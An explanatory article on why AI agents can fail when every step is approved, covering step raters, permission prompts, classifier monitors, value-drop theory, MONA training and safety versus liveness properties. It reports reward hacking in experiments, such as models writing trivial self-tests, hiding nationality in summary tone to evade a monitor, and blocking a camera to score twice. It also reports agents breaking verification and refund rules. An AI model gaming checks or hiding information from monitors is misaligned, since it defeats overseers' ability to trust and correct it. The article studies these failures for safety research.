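# Why AI agents can fail at a task when every step looked reasonable

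## Steps, approvals and outcomes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. To book a trip or fix a bug in a program, for example, it can search the web, run commands, edit files or pay for things. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so people often approve them one at a time. Researchers who train and test agents often grade actions one at a time too. A task can still fail when every action passed these checks, because small costs add up, an early choice rules out something the task needs later, two records no longer match, or the agent drops a requirement.

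A *step* is one action and the result the agent gets back. A *run*, which papers usually call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps from the instruction to the end. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents the run of an agent that operates a computer as s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on, where aₜ is an action such as a click and sₜ is the screenshot that follows it. Step t is the pair (aₜ, sₜ). Filling in a form may take a few steps, and a longer job can take hundreds.

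*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates the agent, which decides on the next action, from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores memory and retries after errors. The harness also performs *context compaction*, which is important on long tasks. When the working history grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. The agent can no longer see whatever the summary leaves out.

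The *outcome* is whether the finished run did what the user asked, judged on the final state of the world. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Judging the outcome still requires some interpretation of what the user wanted. Rosset and colleagues ask "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" and assume that such a user would forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not an extra warranty in the basket. Written tests can wrongly pass or fail a run. Anthropic describes a model that failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

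### A workshop that goes over budget

In an invented example, an organiser asks an agent to arrange a one-day workshop on 12 May with a visiting speaker, for no more than $5,000. The first message also asks for step-free access. The agent proposes five purchases, and the organiser approves each one.

| Purchase | Price | Total so far | Left of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | $2,300 | $2,300 | $2,700 |
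| Catering | $1,400 | $3,700 | $1,300 |
| Recording | $750 | $4,450 | $550 |
| Printing | $350 | $4,800 | $200 |
| Speaker travel | $650 | $5,450 | −$450 |

Every price is fair, and the workshop is $450 over its limit.

The organiser is a *step rater*, a person or model that approves, rejects or scores steps one at a time. A rater with a *single-step view* sees only the proposed step and a fixed amount of immediate context, so the fare looks reasonable. A rater with a *full-history view* sees the instruction and every step so far, so it can add up the prices and would refuse the fifth purchase.

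But refusing it doesn't save the workshop, because the speaker still has to travel and $200 won't cover the trip. If the agent can't return what it has already bought, and the recording and printing were optional, the trip became unaffordable when the agent bought the recording, which left $550 for a $650 trip. To object at that point, the organiser would have needed to know the running total and the ticket price, which nobody had looked up yet.

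### Who rates steps, and what they see

The most familiar rater is a user who approves actions live. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, reproduces a typical permission prompt. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a line noting that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" This is very nearly a pure single-step view, because the prompt leaves out the original instruction and the earlier steps, though users can remember them or scroll back. How much people actually check is a question for studies of live approval.

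Users also aren't asked to approve every step. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, and its prompt offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which for a shell command saves a rule that covers future sessions in the same project. A user who "approved everything" may have approved much of it in advance, by category. For web tasks in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to approve website access and review requests for confirmation, and then to check the result before relying on it. The approvals don't replace that check of the outcome.

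Annotators put *step labels*, such as "correct" or "first mistake", on finished runs, and researchers use the labels to train or test other models. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 such labels on 1,000 runs by five models, on tasks that ranged from answering questions with a search tool to handling customer requests. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Unlike a user at a permission prompt, they had official solutions, suggested labels from three AI models, and the whole run, including how it ended. Even so, they gave the top mark to 64.3% of steps in the failed runs from one of the four task sets, a test of tool use over several turns.

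Annotators also need a convention for the steps that follow a mistake. Fan and colleagues had theirs mark every later step that depends on the mistake as wrong too, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical reasoning data that records only the position of the first wrong step, because what "correct" means may be unclear after that. Two data sets can therefore differ on a late step even when their annotators agree about what the agent did.

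The rater can also be a model that reviews actions while the agent works. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic now makes this mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls so that hostile text on a web page can't manipulate the classifier. This precaution is reasonable, but if a step is an action plus its result, the classifier receives only the action. If a venue's confirmation had mentioned a six o'clock closing time, the classifier would not have received that information.

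OpenAI made a different tradeoff for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model gets a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs, plus the exact action awaiting approval. The reviewing model runs only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can act without review.

Other models judge runs after they finish. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built uses the user's goal and the complete run to score how well the agent carried out the work, and gives a separate yes or no for the outcome. Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to reproduce their annotators' labels. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6% of the step labels but correctly located the first mistake, or found that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs.

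### Three questions behind one approval

"Approved" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion about step rating comes from running them together.

A rater may be deciding whether a step is permitted, as live gatekeepers do. The Claude Code classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for, touch unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to stem from hostile content the agent has read. Anthropic's list of actions it blocks by default includes mass deletion of cloud storage, releasing software to live systems, and exposing passwords. A clumsy or pointless edit to an ordinary file in the working directory never reaches the classifier. Its approval means that the agent may take the step, and is almost no evidence of whether the task is going well.

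A rater may instead ask whether a step is *sensible given what is known*. That depends on what the agent could have known at the time, so bad luck doesn't count against it. Rosset and colleagues score conduct this way. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full credit, although the user ends up with nothing. The agent also isn't penalized for sold-out tickets or closed businesses. It loses points for avoidable faults, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt.

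When the verifier scored GPT-5 on one set of web tasks, 63.5% of runs passed on conduct and 39.9% passed on outcome. So in at least 23.6% of runs, the agent did well by the verifier's standard but the user didn't get what they wanted. But the conduct score comes from a checklist for the whole run, so it doesn't show how many of those runs would have passed a step-by-step review.

The third possibility is that the rater wants to know whether a step *makes success more likely*. This needs a definition. The *value* at a point in a run is the probability that the task will succeed from there, for a stated agent that carries on from that point:

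Vₜ = P(success | the instruction, steps 1 to t, this agent continues)

The *value drop* at step t is Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ. The definition has to specify the agent because a more capable agent may recover from a booking that would make a weaker one fail. Researchers can estimate value by restarting the agent many times from the same point and measuring how often it succeeds. If 8 of 10 restarts succeed from just before a step and 3 of 10 from just after it, the estimated drop is 0.5.

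A *process reward model* is a model trained to score steps, but Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some papers use the name for a model that estimates whether a step is correct and others for one that estimates whether the run will end well. The labels in *AgentProcessBench* combine the two. A step earns +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Fan and colleagues found that the models they examined closely had the most trouble with steps labelled 0. They explain that the usefulness of an exploratory step often shows only later, for instance in whether the agent uses the evidence it found. A rater who has to score the step immediately doesn't have that information.

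In the workshop example, what the organiser permits can differ from what would help the task succeed. Charging the speaker's fare to another project's account would bring the total under $5,000, but the organiser would forbid it. Booking a venue can be permitted and sensible and still lower the chance of success.

### Three more ways for the workshop to fail

The venue is non-refundable and closes at six. Two weeks after the agent pays for it, the speaker turns out to need an evening session. Nobody had mentioned this when the organiser approved the booking, so seeing the full history wouldn't have helped. If the speaker already knew, asking before payment would have revealed the problem, and a careful rater might have insisted on asking before any non-refundable purchase. If the speaker's plans changed after payment, asking earlier would have revealed nothing. For some failures, there is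 a proof that no step rater could have detected them.

Suppose the agent sends invitations for 12 May, as the organiser wanted. Later the venue asks to move the booking to 13 May, and the agent agrees. The invitations were right when the agent sent them, and the move costs nothing and there is a good reason for it. But nobody corrects the invitations, so the guests arrive on 12 May and find the building locked. A rater who sees only the booking change has no reason to object. A rater who also sees the invitations can spot the conflict, but fixing it requires sending the guests a correction, which the agent never proposed.

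The agent never acts on the request for step-free access. This is an *omission*, meaning a required action that never happens, so there is no step to reject. The organiser could have caught it only indirectly, by remembering the first message when payment came up and refusing to pay for the venue until the agent had checked the entrance. A model rater may no longer have that message. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with its own classifier, which re-reads the conversation at each check to find limits the user has set, such as an instruction not to deploy before a review. If context compaction has removed the message, the limit can be lost too. Anthropic advises writing anything that must hold as a fixed rule. That works for "never deploy", but it is harder to see what rule would guard against a missing ramp.

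Checking the receipts, the closing time, the date on the invitations and the front door at the end of the run would expose the overspent budget, the early closing, the mismatched dates and the forgotten ramp. By then the money is spent and the guests have the wrong date, which is why steps are rated as well. When a run fails even though every step was approved, either the rater lacked the information that would have exposed the problem, or the rater had it and missed the problem. Raters can miss problems even when they see the whole run. The outside annotators hired by Rosset and colleagues reversed 16.6% of their own outcome judgements after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure, though some of them may simply have deferred to it. More context helps a rater who lacked information but does little for one who already had it. Which of these failures could a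 step rater have caught, and with what information?

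## When approving every step would be enough

If the workshop organiser could see exactly how much each purchase changed the chance of a successful day, approving purchases one at a time would work extremely well. A theorem from 2002 shows precisely how well. Problems arise when the organiser has only a rough idea of those changes, or can answer only yes or no.

### Where a failed run loses its chance

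Write Δₜ for the value drop at step t, Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ. Before the first step, V₀ is just the agent's success rate on the task. After the last step, T, the matter is settled, so the value equals the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the sum of the drops, every value in between cancels:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T = V₀ − Y

Say an agent completes a task 80% of the time. In one run its chance of success, or value, goes from 0.80 to 0.70, recovers to 0.75 and then falls to 0. The drops are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.75, which add up to the starting value, V₀. The drops in any failed run add up to V₀ in the same way, so if the agent had any chance to begin with, at least one step must have lowered it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates such values by restarting coding agents, and uses this sum to divide responsibility for a failure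 among the steps. Each step's share is its drop divided by V₀. Here the last step's share is 94%, and the middle step's share is negative because the agent partly recovered there.

But a drop doesn't have to be anyone's mistake, because the result of a good action may be bad luck. If Qₜ is the chance of success after the agent has chosen its action but before the result arrives, the drop splits in two:

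Δₜ = (Vₜ₋₁ − Qₜ) + (Qₜ − Vₜ)

The first bracket is how much the action lowered the value, and the second is luck, which averages out to zero. Suppose everything for the workshop is ready except the printed programmes, and the agent always uses the best courier available, which delivers on time 19 times out of 20. This time the parcel is late and the workshop fails. The value falls from 0.95 to 0, but the whole drop is in the second bracket, so a rater who approved the order did nothing wrong.

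Separating the quality of a step from luck is hard for real agents, because an agent that has sent an email can't unsend it and try again. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, found a way to do it without restarts. They divide the probability that a model gives an action after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the probability it gave that action before. They prove that the logarithm of this ratio, times a constant, equals the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the average action from the same point. This score doesn't depend on luck in the result. The proof assumes that training found the best policy for its objective, and the advantage refers to whatever that training rewarded, which may not be what the user wants. Still, in their tests the score was better than existing process reward models at predicting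 which runs would succeed.

### A rater who knew every loss

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies by looking at single actions. Their version covers endless runs in which later rewards count for less. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use a version for runs of a fixed length:

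J(π) − J(μ) = E[A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T]

Here J is a policy's success rate, π is the agent, and μ is the baseline policy. Aₜ is the advantage of the agent's t-th action under μ, which is the chance of success if μ takes over just after the action minus the chance if μ takes over just before it. The average is over the situations the agent itself gets into.

Now let μ be the best possible policy. No action can improve on it, so every advantage is zero or negative, and ℓₜ = −Aₜ is the *loss* at step t. The lemma becomes:

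best success rate − agent's success rate = E[ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T]

To see why this holds, we can imagine an expert who follows the best policy taking over from the agent partway through. The success rate is the best possible if the expert takes over before the first step, and the agent's own if the expert never does. Each one-step delay in the handover lowers the success rate, on average, by exactly the loss from the extra action the agent takes. Adding up these average losses over all the steps gives the agent's whole shortfall from the best possible success rate.

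A rater who knew the loss at every step, and made the agent think again whenever it was above zero, would turn a poor agent into the best policy, as long as the agent eventually came up with an action that had no loss. This works even when the consequences of a choice appear much later, because the loss falls on the step where the agent made the choice. It also works for omissions. If the agent never asks about step-free access, the loss falls on the step where it makes a non-refundable payment for a venue with stairs, or at the latest where it reports the job finished. The rater can't prevent bad luck, since even the best policy uses a courier that is sometimes late.

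The rater has to score how much a step changes the chance of success, not how high that chance is afterwards. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example from mathematical reasoning. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. A search procedure that keeps whichever partial solution has the higher chance keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that an agent trained to maximise these changes, called advantages, ends up with the best policy whichever policy they are measured under, while an agent trained on chances of success can end up with a worse one. A user at a permission prompt can likewise approve a harmful step late in a run that is going well, because almost any step would still leave the task likely to succeed.

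Setlur and colleagues also trained models to predict these changes. Using the models to search for solutions was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. So step ratings can be useful in practice, at least in mathematics, where a computer can restart a solution from any line and check the final answer.

For training, though, step ratings may be less necessary than they seem. Jia and colleagues prove that if the data cover the situations and actions that matter, learning from final outcomes alone needs no more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to a factor that grows moderately with the length of the run. This weakens one common argument for paying people to label steps. It doesn't affect the argument for live approval, which is that somebody can stop a non-refundable payment before it happens.

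### What a yes or no leaves out

No real rater knows the losses exactly, and nobody would use a system that stopped for every loss of a thousandth. In practice, a rater approves any step whose loss seems smaller than some tolerance.

Suppose a task starts with a value of 0.80, and the agent takes 20 steps that each lower it by 0.03. A rater that rejects any drop above 0.05 approves all 20 steps, and the value falls by 0.60 to 0.20. The rater applied its rule correctly every time, but a task that would probably have succeeded will now probably fail.

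The general bound follows directly from the lemma. If a run has T steps and the rater lets through losses of up to τ each, then

shortfall ≤ T × τ

With 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, the permitted shortfall is 1.00, so nothing is guaranteed. Limiting the shortfall to 0.10 would require a tolerance of 0.005 for 20 steps and 0.0005 for 200. The same factor T appears in guarantees for agents that learn from an expert, such as those trained with *AggreVaTe*, a method that teaches an agent to choose actions from which an expert could finish with little further loss. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the resulting agent's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T times the average error per step, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds of training. Actual losses may be much smaller than these bounds.

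Smaller steps don't help if the tolerance stays the same. A step that loses 0.06 would fail the test above, but the agent could get the same thing approved as two steps that lose 0.03 each. A running total does help. A rater with a full-history view could refuse any step that takes the accumulated loss past 0.10. This would stop the agent at the fourth step, much as an organiser who adds up the prices would refuse the speaker's fare.

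But the rater must be able to measure such small losses. When the chance of success is near one half, a drop of 0.03 is twice its standard error only with about 2,200 restarts from just before the step and another 2,200 from just after it. Shen and colleagues, who had to pay for every restart, used 32 on each side of the largest drop in a run and searched for drops of at least 0.25. People judging by eye are unlikely to detect smaller drops than that.

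### Compared with whom?

The lemma compares the agent with the best policy, whereas the value drop compares it with its own usual behaviour, so the two can lead to completely different conclusions about the same run.

When an agent is measured against its own average performance, its expected drop in value is zero at every step, however bad the agent is, because that average already reflects the steps it tends to take. Suppose an agent always books the cheapest venue without asking about access, and the cheapest venue has stairs. Its value is 0 from the first message to the last, so no step lowers it. Measured against an organiser who would have asked, nearly all the value is lost at the payment. Shen and colleagues classify tasks with a success rate of at most one in eight as doomed from the start, with "nothing to localize". This category can be sizeable, since one of their agents failed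 28 of 150 programming tasks in all eight attempts.

Setlur and colleagues show that using the strongest available baseline can fail too. A very capable policy can recover from almost any position, so almost no step seems harmful. The lemma still holds, but the whole loss appears at the final step, when the agent submits a wrong answer that nobody can take back, and by then it is too late to warn a rater.

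One way they build a baseline of adjustable strength is to let the agent try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and a checker can always spot a success, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical step that lowers the agent's chance of success on a single attempt from 10% to 2%.

| Attempts allowed | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Drop |
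|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The step is easiest to notice with a baseline in the middle of the range. Setlur and colleagues found the same in their experiments, where baselines with K above 1, but not too large, improved the agent most.

A strong baseline can also mislead a weaker agent. Ross and Bagnell, who introduced AggreVaTe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), note that an expert's expected cost predicts an agent's own results only if the agent can act about as well as the expert from then on. Suppose the agent can book either a hotel that provides everything or a cheap empty hall that needs six separate suppliers. An experienced organiser might succeed 95% of the time with the hall and 90% with the hotel. The agent, which loses track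 of suppliers, might succeed 40% of the time with the hall and 85% with the hotel. The hall is the better choice judged by the organiser's success rates, but it would be a serious mistake for this agent.

The standard the rater should use depends on what happens after the booking. If the rater will catch and correct every later mistake with the suppliers, the hall is a fine choice. If the agent will be mostly on its own, the rater should judge the booking by what this agent is likely to do next.

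### Approval with foresight

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The overseer has to supply the foresight, because the agent doesn't look for the action with the best consequences. Christiano argued that failures would be milder with this design, since an overseer who rates carelessly gets a careless agent, while a badly specified goal could produce an agent that works against its owner. The drawback is that the agent will pass up a good action if it doesn't look good to the overseer.

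Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The researchers call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps and none of them would be enough alone. A rater who looks at each step separately may well find nothing wrong.

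Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the reward that follows it:

rₜ + expected (rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T)

MONA adjusts it to increase only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

rₜ + approvalₜ

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It plays the same role as the advantage in the lemma, but the overseer must give it without seeing what the action led to. Because later rewards are never credited to earlier steps, training gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that would earn reward later. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps.

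Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings, with the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The model earned reward when its code passed its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate, better set. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones.

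In another setting, a model summarised a loan application and then made the decision from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its decisions. The researchers once accidentally ran the experiment with the penalty reversed, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor can't have caused the hiding.

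The last setting was a small grid where an agent is rewarded for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game if it sees this. An agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original team's released data for a neural-network version. Under ordinary training, 91.5% of runs ended in hacking, compared with 0% under MONA, where 99.9% showed the intended behaviour.

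Those results used an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best run still showed no hacking, but the agent did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so undertraining probably explains some of the poor performance. The absence of hacking is also less reassuring because an agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it.

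Whether approval prevented hacking in the loan setting depended on where the approval came from. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a measurement by letting a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish the task and using its result as the approval. Hacking returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. Rating steps by restarting the agent and counting successes has a similar weakness, since the count is only as good as the test of success. If hiding nationality in a summary passes that test, even an exact measurement will give a high rating to hiding it.

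### What the overseer cannot foresee

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only one incentive. It doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer for each test. It also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer about its current action, or from pursuing a long scheme for reasons unrelated to this training. They recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, because bad behaviour within one step is usually easier to notice than bad behaviour spread over many.

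Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the method's inventors, why MONA would discourage trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the grading model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. So the method depends on an overseer who rates the first step of a hack at least slightly below an honest step. Lindner thinks people usually would, because the first step of a hack tends to look strange.

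The researcher Richard Ngo raised an older objection in 2020, that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. In the interview, Filan narrowed the concern to overseers who can tell that a plan will produce excellent results but can't tell how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff of a hack won't reward it, and one who foresees both the payoff and the method will reject it. Filan's example is an agent that sets up a company, where the overseer can predict that the company will make money but not how. Lindner agreed that MONA could fail in such cases, though he expects them to be rare when a person thinks the plan through. A prediction market is riskier because some traders may spot the hidden trick and bet on the high reward without explaining it.

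The opposite case is a good plan that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it, if it could have learned it at all. Filan, who follows computer Go, considers this a poor example because Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and looking ten moves ahead is often enough to make sense of an unfamiliar move. Lindner argues more broadly that judging is easier than inventing. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it himself, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. That seems right for proposals whose merits are clear once someone points them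 out. How far the argument extends beyond them is an empirical question, and Filan suggested testing it by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how much better than the amateur it could become.

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice most hacks and patch them. They meant it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. It was not designed to correct honest mistakes, and it can prevent only those the overseer foresees. If neither the agent nor the overseer thinks to ask when the venue closes, the overseer fully approves the booking, and training on that approval teaches the agent to book the same way next time.

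## Failures that a step rater cannot see in principle

Some failures get past even an expert rater who pays full attention, because the step that ruins the task looks exactly like a step that a good run needs. This differs from the case where an overseer never thinks to ask when the venue closes, since that overseer could have asked.

### Two date formats

Suppose an agent records the dates of several events in a spreadsheet, including a workshop on 12 May. It can write that date as 12/05, with the day first, or as 05/12, with the month first. Much later, it reads the dates back to send reminders and again has to assume a format. Either format works if the agent uses the same one both times. If it doesn't, the workshop's guests get a reminder for 5 December.

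| Agent writes | Agent reads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Day first | Day first | Success |
| Month first | Month first | Success |
| Day first | Month first | Failure |
| Month first | Day first | Failure |

A rater that sees one step at a time sees each command and its format setting, but not the other command. If it approves every step of both successful runs, it has approved writing in either format and reading in either format. The failing runs contain no other steps, so it approves both of them too. It could stop a failing run only by rejecting a step that also appears in a successful run.

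Showing the rater the spreadsheet might not reveal the date format, because 12/05 could mean 12 May or 5 December. The format would be clear if the spreadsheet also contained a date like 25/05. Showing the rater a few earlier steps helps only if the agent wrote the dates in those steps.

Scores don't solve the problem either. Let W₁ and W₂ be the scores for writing the day first and the month first, and R₁ and R₂ the scores for reading them that way. Then

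(W₁ + R₁) + (W₂ + R₂) = (W₁ + R₂) + (W₂ + R₁)

The left side is the combined score of the two successful runs, and the right side is the combined score of the two failing ones. The two sides are equal whatever the scores are, so the successful runs can't both outscore both failing ones. A rater that approves steps at random fails for a similar reason, with products of probabilities in place of sums of scores. If it decides independently at each step and passes each successful run at least 90% of the time, it also passes at least one of the failing runs at least 90% of the time.

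Abel and colleagues proved the corresponding result for reinforcement learning in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their example, an agent faces two situations with the same two actions available, and the task is to choose a different action in each. Any rewards for single actions that make both correct behaviours optimal also make the incorrect ones optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for adding information to the state removes the counterexample. For the spreadsheet, one extra bit recording which format the agent used for the dates would be enough.

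The rater could also ban month-first dates. This would reject a run that would have gone well, but little would be lost, which is why organisations adopt standard formats. The computer scientist Fred Schneider notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a stricter rule always enforces a looser one, but may also forbid runs that did nothing wrong. In the extreme case, a rater prevents every failure by forbidding everything. The choice of a venue is harder to standardise than a date format.

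None of this contradicts the theorem about a rater who knows the exact loss at every step. The loss from reading the dates as day-first depends on how the agent wrote them in an earlier step, so a rater who can't see that step can't know the loss.

### When two runs look the same

A rater's *view* is everything the rater can use to judge a step. If two runs give identical views at every step but one succeeds and the other fails, no rater with those views can reliably tell them apart.

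A rater that judges each step separately faces a harder problem, because a failing run can get past it without resembling any one successful run. If each of the failing run's views also occurs in some successful run, a rater that never blocks a successful run has to approve them all. Each run with mismatched dates, for example, takes one step from each of the successful runs.

With a full-history view, the rater sees the whole run so far at each step. A failing run now gets past the rater only if every beginning of it is also the beginning of some successful run. This condition is much stricter, and the run that mixes date formats no longer meets it, because no successful run begins with the agent writing dates day first and then starting to read them month first.

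A rater who can't be certain whether a step will lead to failure can still use probabilities. If steps that look the same to the rater lead to success nine times out of ten, it may be sensible to approve them all and accept one failure in ten. A more skilled rater couldn't lower that failure rate without more information.

### Totals, order and agreement

Each price in the overspent workshop could have appeared in one that stayed within budget, so a rater needs the running total and the limit, but not the full history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose keeping a few values like these for each task, including the number of steps so far and whether a person has given approval, and updating them after every step. If the harness stores these values outside the agent's working history, they survive context compaction. Some rules need memory that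 grows without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that compares a number with the sum of all its earlier values, though he expected practical rules to need only modest storage.

Watching the total reveals the problem only at the step that crosses the limit, which for the workshop was too late.

Other steps are fine in one order and wrong in another. A customer-service agent should confirm who a customer is before it opens their order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer wanted to return a digital camera. The agent opened the order before confirming the customer's identity, even though another model was checking its behaviour against the rules. Looking up an order is normal work, so a rater needs to know whether the identity check came first. A rater who sees the full history can tell, but a check of the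 final state can miss the error, because the database may end up the same if the agent confirms the customer's identity after opening the order.

A full history can reveal some conflicts between distant steps, such as mismatched date formats, because it contains both choices. In other cases, one of the records needed for the comparison may be stored elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues used a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there even though its instructions contained the rule. The agent's history may not include how the customer paid, so the researchers' checking system can look this up in the shop's records.

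Records can also disagree for a good reason. When the venue moves the workshop to 13 May, the agent can't change the booking and everyone's invitation at the same instant, so a rule that the dates must match after every step would block every change of date. Schneider explains that a monitor has to prohibit a run that is unacceptable as it stands, even when later steps would repair it, because the run might stop there. An organiser who wants to allow date changes has to tolerate a temporary mismatch and require a later correction, which may never come.

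### Steps that never come

A step rater cannot reject a step the agent never proposes. The theory that explains this comes from the study of ordinary computer programs. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider call any set of acceptable runs a *property* and distinguish two kinds.

In the technical sense used here, a *safety property* forbids some bad thing, which needn't be dangerous. If a run violates one, there is a definite point after which no continuation can undo the violation. "The agent spends no more than $5,000 on non-refundable purchases" is a safety property, because once the agent has spent more, it stays over the limit whatever it does next.

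A *liveness property* requires some good thing to happen eventually. The beginning of a run can't violate it, because the good thing could still happen later. "The agent sends every guest the correct date" is a liveness property if there is no deadline. An agent that hasn't written to anyone after 500 steps might still start at step 501.

For a property P, the two definitions are:

- Safety: every run outside P has a beginning that no continuation can bring into P.
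- Liveness: every possible beginning has some continuation in P.

A rater who sees everything so far can catch every failing run without flagging a successful one if and only if success is a safety property. This follows directly from the definition of safety.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S be the set of runs whose beginnings could all still lead to a run in P. S is a safety property. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because any beginning either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside S, and L contains both kinds.

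A rater that sees the full history can protect part of every task step by step. Unless success is purely a safety property, there is also a part it can't protect. For example, "If the agent reports that it has finished, the work is correct" is a safety property, and the rater can enforce it by refusing a false report of completion. "The agent eventually finishes" is a liveness property, which the rater can't enforce because it can't make a stalled agent complete the work.

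An *execution monitor* watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Like a live step rater, the monitor sees one run and doesn't know what the program will do next. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It cannot guarantee, for example, that customers receive the service they have paid for. It can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the seller delivers, but the seller can simply stop. The organiser has the same problem with the uncorrected invitations. Refusing every further step until the agent writes to the guests may well work, but the agent may also give up.

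A deadline makes an omission detectable. "Every guest has the correct date by 5 May" is a safety property, because once the deadline is missed, no later message can undo that. But the rater detects the failure only at the deadline, perhaps after guests have booked their trains. Schneider noticed that a monitor can't enforce this kind of safety property, since stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program just in time. An agent that must write to the guests within 50 steps would satisfy the rule by stopping after 49, but the guests would still have the wrong date. A reminder on 1 May would be more useful to the organiser.

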